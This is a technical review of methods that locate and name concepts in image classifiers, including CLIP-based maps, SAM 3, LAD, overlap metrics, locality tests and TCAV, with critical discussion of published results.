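concept map = weighted sum of the layer's activation maps, with negative values set to 0

Each layer gives its own map. To choose one, the method masks the channels that matter most to the presence score, one layer at a time, and keeps the map from the layer where masking lowers that score most. Repeating the procedure with the class score gives a contribution score.

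Kuroki and Yamasaki compared the maps with the masks in Broden. They marked the brightest part of each map at many thresholds, averaged the IoU over the thresholds, and rescaled the result so that a random map scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. A map that scores above 0.5 counts as a hit. The table gives the percentage of hits for ResNet-50, counting only each method's top-ranked map. CLIP-Dissect and WWW match each concept to single channels.

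| Concept type | CE-FAM | CLIP-Dissect | WWW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 29.9 | 14.7 | 11.0 |
| Parts | 11.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Materials | 14.5 | 7.0 | 3.2 |
| Colours | 4.4 | 15.4 | 2.5 |

CE-FAM finds objects, parts and materials about twice as often as CLIP-Dissect but is much worse on colours. Kuroki and Yamasaki suggest that a few channels are enough to represent a colour and that adding others brings in noise. Although CE-FAM does better than CLIP-Dissect on parts, its map for a part still misses about eight times out of nine. The figures in the paper's main table are higher, such as 18.5% for parts, because they use the best of four candidate maps, chosen using the human mask, which a user would not have.

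CE-FAM's hit rate was 74.4% on ImageNet images with the class names as concepts. Whole objects from a classifier's own classes are evidently much easier to locate than other concepts, so SALF-CBM's good result on such objects probably doesn't carry over to parts either. A better vision-language model helps somewhat. Replacing CLIP with the newer SigLIP raised the average hit rate for the best of four maps from 24.7% to 29.5%.

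The branch's only input is the classifier's activations, but it is a three-layer network trained to imitate CLIP, so it may combine those activations into concepts that the classifier never computes. Kuroki and Yamasaki also tested the classifier itself. ResNet-50 had labelled an indigo bunting, a blue bird, as a goldfinch, and "yellow" had a large negative contribution to the correct class. When they covered the regions that the "yellow" map marked, the label changed to "indigo bunting". This is direct evidence that those regions caused the mistake, though it comes from a single picture.

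### Present and absent concepts get similar CLIP scores

All these methods take CLIP's scores as their reference. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the scores reflect what is visible. For each of three datasets, it used about ten pairs of a class and a concept, such as "tiger cat" and "tail". For each pair, it compared three groups of photographs, which in this example showed cats with a visible tail, cats without a visible tail, and gondolas, an unrelated class.

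| Dataset | Same class, concept visible | Same class, concept not visible | Unrelated class | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI (monuments) | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| CUB (birds) | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet (objects) | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

The failure rate is how often images without the concept scored higher than images with it, so 50% is chance level. CLIP's "tail" score separates cats from gondolas well but hardly separates cats with visible tails from cats without. No threshold can fix this, because one low enough to catch the visible tails will also produce false detections in images without them.

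The test used few combinations per dataset, and its bird labels came from another detection model, Grounding DINO, whose mistakes would obscure the difference between photographs with and without the concept. The researchers note that photographs without the concept are more often close-ups, which tend to raise CLIP's scores. These problems could explain part of the failure rate, though a user's photographs will include close-ups too.

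CHILI splits CLIP's score into parts and keeps those that come from the object itself. In CLIP's image transformer, each attention head in each layer adds a vector from each image patch, and the image embedding is the sum of these vectors plus a remainder. Taking the dot product of each vector with the phrase's embedding splits the similarity by layer, head and patch. This gives every head its own concept map without drawing red circles on the image.

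CHILI first smooths each map with a median filter, because vision transformers often store general information about the image in a few patches whose position means nothing. It then weights each head by how well its maps match human masks:

weight = average of 1 − exp(−α · IoU)

where α is a constant. With α = 5, for example, an IoU of 0.4 gives a weight of 0.86, and an IoU of 0.05 gives 0.22. The weighted maps form the "object" part of the score and the rest forms the "context" part, which CHILI discards.

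The correction made the scores better at distinguishing images with the concept from images of the same class without it. The AUC rose from 0.495 to 0.596 on ImageNet, from 0.550 to 0.587 on the monuments and from 0.485 to 0.533 on the birds. The corrected scores are still poor detectors, since an AUC of 0.5 is chance. The mean IoU for concepts on ImageNet rose only from 46.2% to 47.7%. A bottleneck model that used the corrected scores lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on each dataset.

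CHILI also loses the main advantage of using CLIP, because it needs concept masks. To calculate the weights, Kazmierczak and colleagues used the mask of one randomly chosen concept for each training image. Anyone with that many masks could train detectors directly on the main model's activations.

### SAM 3

Segmentation models offer sharper outlines. SAM 3, which Meta released in November 2025, takes a short noun phrase such as "yellow school bus" and marks the pixels of every matching object. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes training data with 4 million different phrases, including "hard negatives", which seem to fit an image but don't. The paper's benchmark combines mask quality and accuracy in deciding whether the concept is present into one score. SAM 3 scored 54.1, compared with 24.6 for the best earlier system and 72.8 for people.

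One part of SAM 3 estimates the probability that the concept appears anywhere in the image, called the presence score. Another part proposes objects and scores how well each one matches the phrase naming the concept. SAM 3 multiplies each object's match score by the presence score and keeps the object if the result is at least 0.5. For example, it discards an object with a match score of 0.9 if the presence score is 0.3, because 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27.

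The presence score is the weaker part. When Carion and colleagues replaced it with the judgement of a separate model trained to check for missed objects, the benchmark score rose by 7.2 points. Wu, Liu and Zhen (2026) found in *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* that the presence score often rejects concepts that SAM 3 could have located. For "camouflaged object", SAM 3 returned a result for only 2% of images that contained one, and the average IoU was 0.01. When they set the presence score to 1 and changed nothing else, the IoU rose to 0.47. But this also stops SAM 3 from reporting that a concept is absent.

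Whether SAM 3 detects a concept can depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. On the same photographs, it accepted "glass" in 93% of cases and "see-through object" in 1%, although its internal map located the glass almost equally well for both phrases (IoU of 0.88 and 0.84). *Training-Free Generalized Few-Shot Segmentation through Open-Vocabulary Semantic Arbitration* (2026) reports that SAM 3 returned no masks for prompts such as "a photo of a dog", the form that works well with CLIP. A missing mask may therefore mean that the concept is absent or only that the phrase was wrong. Carion and colleagues say that some specialised image collections are outside SAM 3's current scope without further training, so a specialist term like "pigment network" would need testing on labelled images first.

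SAM 3 also segments objects that don't match the phrase it is given. *From Pixels to Concepts* (2026) tests segmentation models on 2,146 edited images, each paired with a correct phrase and a plausible but misleading one. According to Wu and colleagues' summary, SAM 3 and other models often return an accurate mask for the misleading phrase. An explanation built on such a mask would outline a real object precisely but give it the wrong name.

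SAM 3 has been tested much less as a source of explanations than as a source of masks. *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* (2026) uses it to locate concepts for a network that learns new tasks one after another. Replacing SAM 3 with an older combination of models, GroundedSAM, slightly lowered the network's performance. This shows that better masks helped training, but it doesn't show that the masked concepts explain the network's decisions. OCCAM comes closer to showing that because it tests the effect of removing the regions that SAM 3 marks, though its scores also depend on the language model and the inpainting model.

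### A description of the image or of the model

The main objection to using CLIP or SAM 3 in this way is that the result describes the image and not the main model. If someone replaced a bird classifier with a program that guesses at random, SAM 3's outline of the beak and CLIP's red-circle map would stay the same. The same objection applies to every detector that runs on the raw image.

An independent detector is still useful for choosing which region to remove, as in OCCAM, but the evidence about the model then comes from how its output changes when that region is removed. SALF-CBM and CE-FAM offer a partial alternative by reading the main model's activations, but SALF-CBM replaces the classifier and CE-FAM adds a network that could compute concepts of its own.

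### Language-Anchored Decomposition

Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, published a more direct reply in July 2026. Their method, Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), uses CLIP to name concepts but builds the explanation from the frozen classifier's own activations. It adapts non-negative matrix factorisation, which CRAFT and similar methods use to split activations into a few recurring patterns:

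A ≈ S × Wᵀ

Each row of A holds the activations in one grid cell of one image. Each column of W is a pattern of activations, or concept vector, and S records how much of each pattern every cell contains. No entry of S or W may be negative. Ordinary factorisation learns both S and W, and people have to guess what each pattern means. In LAD, GPT-4o-mini instead proposes 25 phrases per class. LAD fills S with CLIP's red-circle similarities for these phrases and learns only W, so every pattern has a name from the start.

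For a new image, LAD uses the same W but no longer uses CLIP's scores. It finds the non-negative amounts of each pattern that best reproduce the classifier's activations. Suppose "pointy ears" has the vector (2, 0) and "whiskers" has (1, 1). A cell with activations (3, 1) then contains one unit of each, since (2, 0) + (1, 1) = (3, 1), while a cell with (4, 0) contains two units of "pointy ears" and no "whiskers". The amounts of a concept across all cells form its concept map.

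A different classifier would give different maps, so the simplest form of the objection does not apply to LAD. To show that the patterns matter to the decision, Akash and colleagues added the most important ones back step by step (insertion) or removed them (deletion) and measured the effect on the classifier's predictions. Higher scores are better for both. The results are for a ResNet-34 on 500 ImageNet classes.

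| Method | Named concepts | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAD | Yes | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| FACE | No | 0.952 | 0.939 |
| CRAFT | No | 0.918 | 0.808 |
| ICE | No | 0.907 | 0.545 |
| LAD with S learned instead of fixed | No | 0.942 | 0.507 |

LAD's patterns clearly affect the classifier, about as much as those of the best method that doesn't name its patterns. This is good evidence that the explanation concerns the model. Akash and colleagues also argue from the last row that language steers the method towards patterns that matter to the classifier. But FACE uses no language and has the highest deletion score, and CRAFT, which also learns both matrices, scores far above 0.507. The low score may therefore come from how Akash and colleagues learned S. Their change also removed the words and the fixed values together.

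The scores don't measure whether the names are correct. If someone swapped the labels "pointy ears" and "whiskers" after the fit, every number in the table would stay the same. A pattern could also score well because its name is wrong. Kazmierczak and colleagues found that CLIP's score for a part mostly follows the class, so the CLIP map for "pointy ears" may be high all over a cat. The fit would then assign "pointy ears" a general cat pattern, and removing that pattern would change the prediction.

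A simple control would be to repeat the fit for cats with phrases from an unrelated class, such as "bell tower" and "brick exterior". If the deletion score stayed near 0.9, the words would not be contributing to it. Akash and colleagues report no such control and don't compare the maps with human masks. They do show that "maple neck" falls on the neck of the guitar in several photographs, while FACE's leading pattern moves from one part to another. They chose these examples by a fixed rule, which guards against picking the best ones, but judged the positions by eye.

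The percentages that LAD shows to users give each concept's share of the reconstructed activations. The formula doesn't include the classifier's final weights, so a concept could make up a large share of the activations and still have little effect on the class score.

The results outside everyday photographs are mixed. On images of the retina, LAD had the best deletion score, 0.954 against 0.863 for FACE. On photographs of skin lesions, it again had the best score, but only 0.418. The concepts there mostly covered the edge of the lesion and the surrounding skin, so removing them left most of the evidence inside the lesion intact. For melanoma, the named concepts included "surrounding redness" and "scaly patches", so a dermatologist reading the explanation would learn little about what the classifier used.

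On a vision transformer, the deletion score dropped to 0.02, partly because the final layer uses a separate summary vector that the removal doesn't affect, so the score is not comparable with the others. But the maps were also poor. The map for "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head, and the map for "cold blooded", which is not a visible feature, marked the rocks and water around a crocodile. Akash and colleagues call this a negative result and conclude that transformers need a different method.

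## Checking the detected position

Akash and colleagues judged LAD's maps by eye, as Lucieri and colleagues did with their maps of faces. To measure the accuracy of a detected position, researchers need human annotations, a rule for comparing the map with them, and a baseline score from a map made without information about the concept.

### Measures of overlap

IoU mixes two kinds of error. Precision is the share of the marked pixels that lie on the concept, and recall is the share of the concept that the map marks. Together they determine IoU:

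1/IoU = 1/precision + 1/recall − 1

Another kind of measure checks only whether the map's highest point, or peak, falls near a point an annotator clicked. The table compares three invented maps for a beak of 1,000 pixels.

| Map | Precision | Recall | IoU | Peak on the beak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 pixels, all on the beak | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Yes |
| 1,000 pixels, half of them on the beak | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | Probably |
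| 10,000 pixels, covering the whole bird | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | Not necessarily |

The 200-pixel map would show a reader where the beak is, despite its low IoU. The map of the whole bird has perfect recall but doesn't distinguish the beak from a wing. Large maps therefore have an advantage if only recall is measured, as small maps do if only precision is measured.

Papers use different names for the same measures. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports recall against boxes as "REP". It also reports "inclusion", which counts a success if the marked region contains the annotator's point, so a map that marks the whole image always succeeds. *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by drawing a 90 by 90 pixel box around the map's peak and counting a success if the box contains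 the labelled part. Peak measures need only point labels and no threshold for the map, but they ignore the rest of the map, and the result depends on the box's size.

### How the threshold limits the score

Computing IoU requires deciding which pixels of the map count as marked. A common rule is to mark a fixed share of them, such as the brightest 2% that Lucieri and colleagues used. This rule limits the score, because the overlap can't be larger than the smaller of the two regions and the union can't be smaller than the larger one. The highest possible IoU is therefore the smaller area divided by the larger.

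| Share of the image the concept covers | Highest IoU | Highest recall | Highest precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 8% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

With a 2% threshold, a map marks 2% of the image, so its IoU with a concept that covers 8% can't exceed 0.25. A score of 0.24 is therefore almost perfect for that concept, but it is mediocre for one that covers 2%, where the maximum is 1. Averages over concepts of different sizes hide this difference. Reporting the maximum possible IoU next to each score makes the scores easier to interpret, as does measuring precision and recall at many thresholds.

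Choosing the best threshold instead of a fixed one requires some labelled positions, which must not come from the test images. In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) examined methods that learn to locate objects from whole-image labels. They found that these methods relied on full position labels to choose their settings, even though they are meant to work without them. When every method could use only the same small set of labelled positions to choose its settings, the five most recent ones were not much better than CAM, the simple heatmap that multiplies each cell's activations by the class vector. None of them matched a model trained directly on that small set. Anyone who has enough masks to tune a map should therefore also try training a detector on them.

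### Baselines

Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so a map can score well without using the image. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020) includes a baseline that draws the same round blob at the centre of every picture. *On Label Granularity and Object Localization* (2022) gives a formula for it:

value at a pixel = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here d is the pixel's distance from the centre, and σ sets the width of the blob. The paper uses 224 by 224 pixel images and a σ of 56, then rescales the values to between 0 and 1. Marking every pixel above 0.5 gives a circle with a radius of about 65 pixels, which covers roughly a quarter of the image. If the threshold can take any value, σ makes no difference, because every width produces the same set of circles. With a fixed list of thresholds, the circles depend on σ, so several values are worth trying.

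For peak measures, the simplest baseline is a random point. On a 224 by 224 image, Huang and colleagues' box covers 16% of the area, so a random peak would succeed at most 16% of the time. They tested Koh and colleagues' bottleneck design on the CUB birds with eight backbones. Its peaks succeeded for 18.9% to 26.2% of concepts with the five convolutional networks, and for 11.7% to 13.7% with the three transformers. If their images were the usual 224 by 224, the transformers did no better than chance. A peak fixed at the centre would probably do better than a random one, since Huang and colleagues cropped the photographs to the bird.

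Neither baseline can detect a map that finds the right object but the wrong part of it. Scoring the map of a different concept against the same masks can reveal this error. If the "beak" map has an IoU of 0.30 with the beak masks and the "wing" map has 0.28, both maps probably just mark the bird. If the "wing" map has only 0.05, the "beak" map contains information about beaks in particular. The comparison works best with concepts that occur in the same images, since a "wheel" map would score badly on the beak masks even if the "beak" map only marked the bird.

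### Wrong maps and wrong evidence

A low score can mean that the map is wrong about what the detector used, which a better map would fix. The score can also be low because the detector judged the concept from something else in the picture and the map correctly shows this, in which case a better map would not help.

Huang and colleagues give an example of a bird with a grey forehead. A bottleneck model gave "grey forehead" a probability of 86.4%, but a map made with Grad-CAM, which weights a layer's activation maps by their gradients, highlighted the underside of the bird. When they removed the head from the image, the probability fell only to 82.7%, so the map was probably right and the model had inferred the forehead's colour from the rest of the bird. Combining a map with a removal test like this gives four possible results.

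| | Hiding the concept lowers its score a lot | Hiding the concept hardly changes its score |
|---|---|---|
| Map on the concept | The detector probably uses the concept | The map is misleading, or there is enough evidence elsewhere too |
| Map elsewhere | The map is probably wrong | The detector probably uses other evidence |

The right-hand column is harder to interpret because a detector may use several clues. If a grey head and a grey belly are each enough for a high "grey forehead" score, hiding only one of them barely changes the score. Hiding both, or everything except the head, would show whether the head contributes.

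Jeon and colleagues applied both kinds of test to bottleneck models that learn their concepts from CLIP and similar models. For the removal test, they set every pixel in the concept's box to zero and compared the scores before and after. According to a summary by Saralajew and colleagues, the scores remained at 87% to 90% of their original value.

Their comparison also shows that a model can correctly identify which concepts are in an image without locating them correctly. VLG-CBM, which was trained with boxes from an object detector, mostly based its decisions on concepts that GPT-4o judged to be in the image. LF-CBM did so less often but located concepts better.

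### Testing locality

Removing the concept is only half of a locality test. The other half is to change the image outside the concept's region, which should leave the score as it was. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, define the region as the smallest set of input features that is enough to determine the concept. For "red fruit", this would be the pixels of the fruit and none of the background. They propose three metrics:

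- **Leakage:** an optimiser changes the pixels outside the region, without any limit, to move the concept's score as far as possible. The metric is the largest change in the score, averaged over concepts.
- **Intervention:** this replaces the image with another real one that has the same label for the concept. It is the largest difference in score that any such replacement produces, again averaged over concepts.
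- **Masking:** this compares the change in score after covering the concept with the change after covering an unrelated concept elsewhere. A detector that respects locality has a large change for the first and almost none for the second.

Leakage was high even when the detectors had no shortcut to learn. Raman and colleagues made images with a triangle or a square, chosen independently, at each of several positions, so one shape gave no information about another. All their convolutional networks identified the shapes perfectly, but leakage was at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and above 0.9 for networks with seven layers. Depth affected leakage even when they kept the number of weights or the area each unit sees constant. This pattern did not appear in fully connected networks, where width seemed to matter more. Stopping training early, penalising large weights and training on adversarial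 images could not bring leakage much below 0.6 without reducing accuracy.

Optimised noise can fool most neural networks, so high leakage shows that a detector is vulnerable to such noise but doesn't show that it uses the wrong region in ordinary images. The masking results for the same shapes support this interpretation. The seven-layer model had the maximum leakage of 1.000, but covering a shape changed that shape's score by 0.500 and the scores of other shapes by only 0.052.

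The intervention metric uses only real images, but its result depends on the detector's accuracy as well as its locality. Swapping one photograph of a red beak for another changes the beak as well as the background, so a detector that is less confident on dark red beaks would get a worse result even if its output depended only on the beak.

Raman and colleagues mainly used the metric to test whether varied training data helps. They trained models on 25% to 100% of the concept combinations in each dataset. With half of the combinations, the metric fell to 0.06 for the artificial shapes and to 0.14 for both the CUB birds and the everyday photographs of COCO.

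Masking comes closest to providing the information that users of concept maps need. The table shows the average change in score for two kinds of photograph. Concept embedding models represent each concept by a vector instead of one number, and ProbCBM also represents the uncertainty of that vector.

| Dataset | Model | Concept covered | Unrelated concept covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | Ordinary bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
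| CUB | LF-CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CUB | Concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| CUB | ProbCBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| COCO (objects) | Ordinary bottleneck | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | Concept embedding model | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO | ProbCBM | 0.024 | 0.008 |

In the bird images, covering the correct part affected the predictions barely more than covering a wrong one. For example, covering a tail did not change the prediction of its colour. This difference was larger for COCO, whose objects appear in more varied combinations.

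Raman and colleagues recommend concept embedding models and ProbCBM, partly because they had lower leakage on the artificial shapes. The masking results don't support this recommendation well. For the concept embedding model, covering a shape changed that shape's score by 0.380 and the scores of other shapes by 0.355, so the model was much less local than the ordinary bottleneck. ProbCBM had the best ratio on COCO, but its score for an object fell by only 0.024 when the object disappeared.

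The changes on the birds are small partly because they are averaged over all 112 attributes, most of which any one bird lacks. Covering a blue wing, for example, shouldn't much change the score for "red wing", which is already low. Raman and colleagues avoided this problem in a further test by including only tail attributes that the model had predicted with at least 75% confidence. Confidence still changed little, even with masks that reached up to 30% of the image's width from the centre of the tail. Filling the masks with the average colour instead of black gave similar results, so the dark patches that complicate occlusion are not the cause.

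### Why correlated concepts defeat locality

A theorem by Raman and colleagues describes when a detector can succeed without looking at its concept at all. Suppose a model already recognises some concepts perfectly, and s of them provide clues about another concept, such as "red crown" for "red throat". Each clue is available in at least a share β of images, and when it is available, it is wrong at most a share α of the time. Then there is a detector that uses only the clues and has an error rate of

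error ≤ α + (1 − β)ˢ

The α covers images in which a clue misleads the detector, and the other term covers images without any clue. With ten clues that are each available in 30% of images and wrong 5% of the time, the bound is 0.05 + 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.078, so the detector would be right in at least 92% of images without using any pixels of the concept. If the model also makes mistakes about the clues at a rate of δ, the bound rises by δ.

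The bound requires the clues to occur independently. If all ten always appear together, 70% of images contain no clue, and the error can be far higher than 7.8%. Bird attributes tend to appear together, so the formula predicts the actual error on CUB poorly. The formula also shows only that such a detector exists, and training may find a better one.

### The audit of CUB

Saralajew and colleagues tested whether the bird labels themselves cause detectors to locate concepts in the wrong place. They used BagNet-33, a convolutional network in which each cell of the grid depends on a patch of only 33 by 33 pixels. Each concept's score is its highest value in any cell, so the patch that determines the score can be identified exactly without a separate method.

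One version was trained on labels copied from the species and another on the original labels for each image. Neither was given body-part positions during training. The table shows how often the peak fell within about 34 pixels of the right body part in images of 224 by 224 pixels.

| Part | Labels copied from the species | Labels for each image |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
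| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| All concepts | 0.42 | 0.48 |

The overall score rose by six points, but scores for different parts of the bird changed a lot in both directions. With copied labels, most detectors point to the head, the most useful place for recognising a species. Head concepts scored 0.80 partly because detectors pointed there whatever their concept, so the drop to 0.59 is not necessarily a loss. Labelling each image separately made the body and wing detectors much better, presumably because these labels can differ between two birds of the same species.

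The detected positions for tails and legs remained close to chance. A circle with a radius of 34 pixels covers about 7% of the image, so a random peak would fall within 34 pixels of a given part up to about 7% of the time, or less if the part is near the edge. With a threshold of 112 pixels, both versions scored 0.95, but a peak fixed at the centre of the image would too, because it is within 112 pixels of everything except the corners.

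In their audit, Saralajew and colleagues also used a version of the different-concept baseline. For pairs of concepts with the same description but different parts, such as a white belly and a white throat, they checked whether the peak was closer to its own part than to the other one. Labels for each image helped only a little by this measure. The peak was closer to its own part in 56.9% of cases with these labels, compared with 51.9% with copied labels and the 50% expected from guessing.

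All these figures cover only concepts that were present, visible and correctly detected. They don't show which area of the image the detectors respond to when they report a part that isn't there.

Saralajew and colleagues tested whether the scores depend on the right part by blurring it and comparing the drop in score with the drop from blurring a random area or an unrelated part. They tested the BagNet version trained on copied labels and a concept embedding model. BagNet's scores range from −1 to 1 and the concept embedding model's from 0 to 1, so the drops are comparable only within each model.

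| Model | Right part blurred | Random area blurred | Unrelated part blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | 0.437 | 0.082 | 0.284 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.034 | 0.017 | 0.031 |

The BagNet scores clearly respond to the bird's body parts, but blurring an unrelated part had almost two thirds of the effect of blurring the part the concept describes. Much of this is due to the head, since blurring it lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered the scores of their own concepts by only 0.135. The concept embedding model's scores hardly changed whichever part was blurred, although blurring the part the concept describes changed the species it predicted in 19.4% of cases.

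Small patches made the detectors less accurate. Concept accuracy was 95.8% for an ordinary ResNet-50 but 90.4% with patches of 33 pixels, 84.0% with 17 and 76.2% with 9. A small patch can't show the shape of a wing, for example. However, Saralajew and colleagues measured accuracy against the copied labels, so part of the drop may only mean that the detectors became worse at recognising the species.

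### Training detectors to be more local

BagNet enforces locality through its design, while other methods encourage it during training, without masks. Huang and colleagues attribute poor locality to average pooling, which mixes the whole image into one list of numbers before the model predicts any concept. They replace it with 2,000 prototypes, which are learned vectors that the model compares with every cell of the grid. The model uses only the best match for each prototype to predict the concepts. Extra terms in the training loss keep the grid aligned with the image and push concepts about the same part towards the same place.

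The new model's peak score rose to between 42.4% and 70.5%, depending on the backbone, with about the same accuracy on species as before. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because concepts were located with prototypes in the new model but with Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, in the older ones. The removal test doesn't have this problem, and it also favoured the new model. Blacking out the relevant part reduced the new model's concept accuracy considerably more than that of a version without the extra training terms.

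*SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) builds the maps into the model's computation. For each concept, a 1 × 1 convolution computes a weighted sum of the activations in each grid cell, as the basic linear detector does. A cross-attention module then combines the resulting maps with a second set of scores, which compare a summary of the whole image with each concept's name. The combined scores determine the class. During training, one loss term rewards correct concepts, and another, the entropy loss, encourages each cell to respond to only a few concepts.

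Zhang and colleagues tested SL-CBM on RIVAL-10, which has about 26,000 images of ten classes and masks for 18 attributes. The table shows how well the maps matched the masks, in percent. Dice, the measure behind Dice loss, equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU) for a single region. The last column shows precision, the overlap divided by the marked area, which they call "compact IoU". They weight all three measures by the model's accuracy on the classes.

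| Model | IoU | Dice | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCBM with ResNet-50 | 6.16 | 9.90 | 21.61 |
| PCBM with a vision transformer | 4.65 | 7.34 | 13.87 |
| CSS | 17.13 | 25.76 | 39.32 |
| SL-CBM | 16.21 | 24.44 | 44.57 |

PCBM converts an existing network into a bottleneck model, and CSS is a bottleneck model based on CLIP. Measured against masks, SL-CBM has the highest precision, but CSS has slightly higher IoU and Dice, so Zhang and colleagues' statement that SL-CBM surpasses the other methods is true only for precision. If the average scores came from a single region, SL-CBM would cover about 20% of a concept and CSS about 23%. SL-CBM's maps are therefore smaller and more precise but not better overall, and more than half of the area they mark still lies outside the concept.

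The entropy loss also needs the right weight. Zhang and colleagues got the best balance with a weight of 5, while larger values made the maps so sparse that the model learned poorly.

Other results favour SL-CBM. It identified concepts more accurately than CSS on RIVAL-10 (90.2% against 85.7%) and on the birds (83.7% against 59.2%). When Zhang and colleagues replaced predicted bird attributes with the correct ones, SL-CBM's predictions improved, while PCBM's and CSS's got worse. This suggests that SL-CBM's scores match their concept names more closely. But its design doesn't guarantee locality, because both the image summary and the self-attention in its transformer backbone can bring in evidence from anywhere in the image.

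### Masking tests on retinal images

Masking can also test detectors whose inner workings are inaccessible. In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) used it to audit how two models detect blood vessels, lesions and the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye) in photographs of the retina. The models were MedSAM, a segmentation model for medical images, and Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model asked about each concept with a fixed prompt.

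The researchers used 40 images, ten from each of four public datasets. They divided each image into about seven pieces, blacked out different combinations of pieces 50 times, and recorded how each concept's score changed. They calculated the correlation between how strongly blacking out pieces affected the concept's region and how much its score changed. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation. The table gives the range of correlations across the four datasets.

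| Concept | MedSAM | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Blood vessels | 0.13 to 0.50 | 0.58 to 0.71 |
| Lesions | 0.41 to 0.62 | 0.18 to 0.45 |
| Optic disc | 0.31 to 0.49 | 0.17 to 0.38 |

Vessels had the highest correlation for Qwen2.5-VL in every dataset, and all four values were statistically significant. For MedSAM, lesions had the highest correlation in three of the four datasets, but only three of the detector's twelve values were significant. A detector that works for one concept can evidently fail for another, and the ranking of concepts can reverse with a different detector.

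The high values for vessels are weaker evidence of correct positions than they seem. Vessels spread across the whole retina, so any mask that hides more of the image also hides more vessels. A model that simply became less confident as the picture got darker would show a similar correlation. Comparing the score with the total area hidden would help rule this out, but Mollapour and colleagues don't report this comparison. Seven pieces per image are also too few to test the position of a small lesion.

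A separate test compared the pieces that seemed to matter most with the true positions of the concepts. MedSAM's AUC for lesions was between 0.18 and 0.41, which is worse than chance, even though its correlations were highest for lesions. The Qwen2.5-VL results for this test are unreliable because many are identical to numbers the paper reports elsewhere for a different measure and dataset.

Mollapour and colleagues also added a date or a hospital logo to the images. This amounts to a locality test, since neither contains information about the retina. They measured how much of the explanation stayed the same by dividing the number of elements found in both the original and new explanations by the number found in at least one. MedSAM's explanations for the optic disc had an overlap of 0.96 to 0.98 when a date was added, but its explanations for vessels had an overlap of only 0.25 to 0.43 when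 the logo was added.

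## Measuring how a concept contributes to the decision

A detector can correctly locate a beak even if the classifier never uses beaks. This can also happen when the detector is trained on the classifier's own activations. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) note in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* that a model may not rely on information that a linear detector can extract from it.

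In one study, researchers trained linear detectors for concepts such as part of speech at 19 stages in the training of Pythia-1B, a small language model. At each stage, they also measured how much of the gradient of the prediction error lay in the directions the detector used, compared with random directions and with detectors for random labels. For several concepts, detection improved and then stayed good, while the share of the gradient in those directions peaked and then fell. The model's predictions had become less sensitive to these concepts even though the concepts could still be detected.

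### TCAV

TCAV, which Kim and colleagues introduced along with their concept vectors, measures how the class score would respond if the activations moved slightly towards the concept:

sensitivity = ∇h(a) · v

The sensitivity of a class score to a concept is the dot product ∇h(a) · v, where a is the list of activations for one image, h is the part of the network that turns them into the class score, ∇h(a) is the gradient of that score, and v is the concept vector, scaled to length 1. If the gradient is (0.5, −0.2) and v is (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14, so moving the activations slightly in the direction of v would raise the score.

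The TCAV score is the share of a class's images with a positive sensitivity to the concept. If five zebra photographs have sensitivities to "striped" of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.02 and −0.9, the TCAV score is 4/5, or 0.8, although the average sensitivity is slightly negative. Kim and colleagues point out that one could use the size of the sensitivities instead of only their sign.

To rule out meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues calculate a TCAV score for each of their retrained vectors, typically 500, and use a t-test to check whether the average differs from 0.5, the value they expect by chance. With so many runs, a consistent difference can be statistically significant even if it is tiny. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error is 0.1/√500, or about 0.0045, so an average of 0.52 is highly significant.

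The test also can't detect a misnamed concept, because all 500 vectors are built from the same concept photographs. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes. A consistent score for "CEO" could therefore come from the suits in the photographs.

Kim and colleagues used TCAV on two widely used image classifiers and found that "red" mattered for fire engines, "striped" for zebras and "Siberian husky" for dogsleds. They recommend a relative version of TCAV for related concepts, whose vectors often overlap. For example, training the "striped" vector against dotted and meshed textures instead of random photographs helps it capture what distinguishes stripes from other patterns.

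TCAV assumes that the class score's response to a tiny step indicates how it would respond to a larger one. This assumption can fail when the class score has levelled off. TCAV also gives little detail at the last layer of many networks, where the class score is a weighted sum of the activations. The gradient is then the same for every image, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1.

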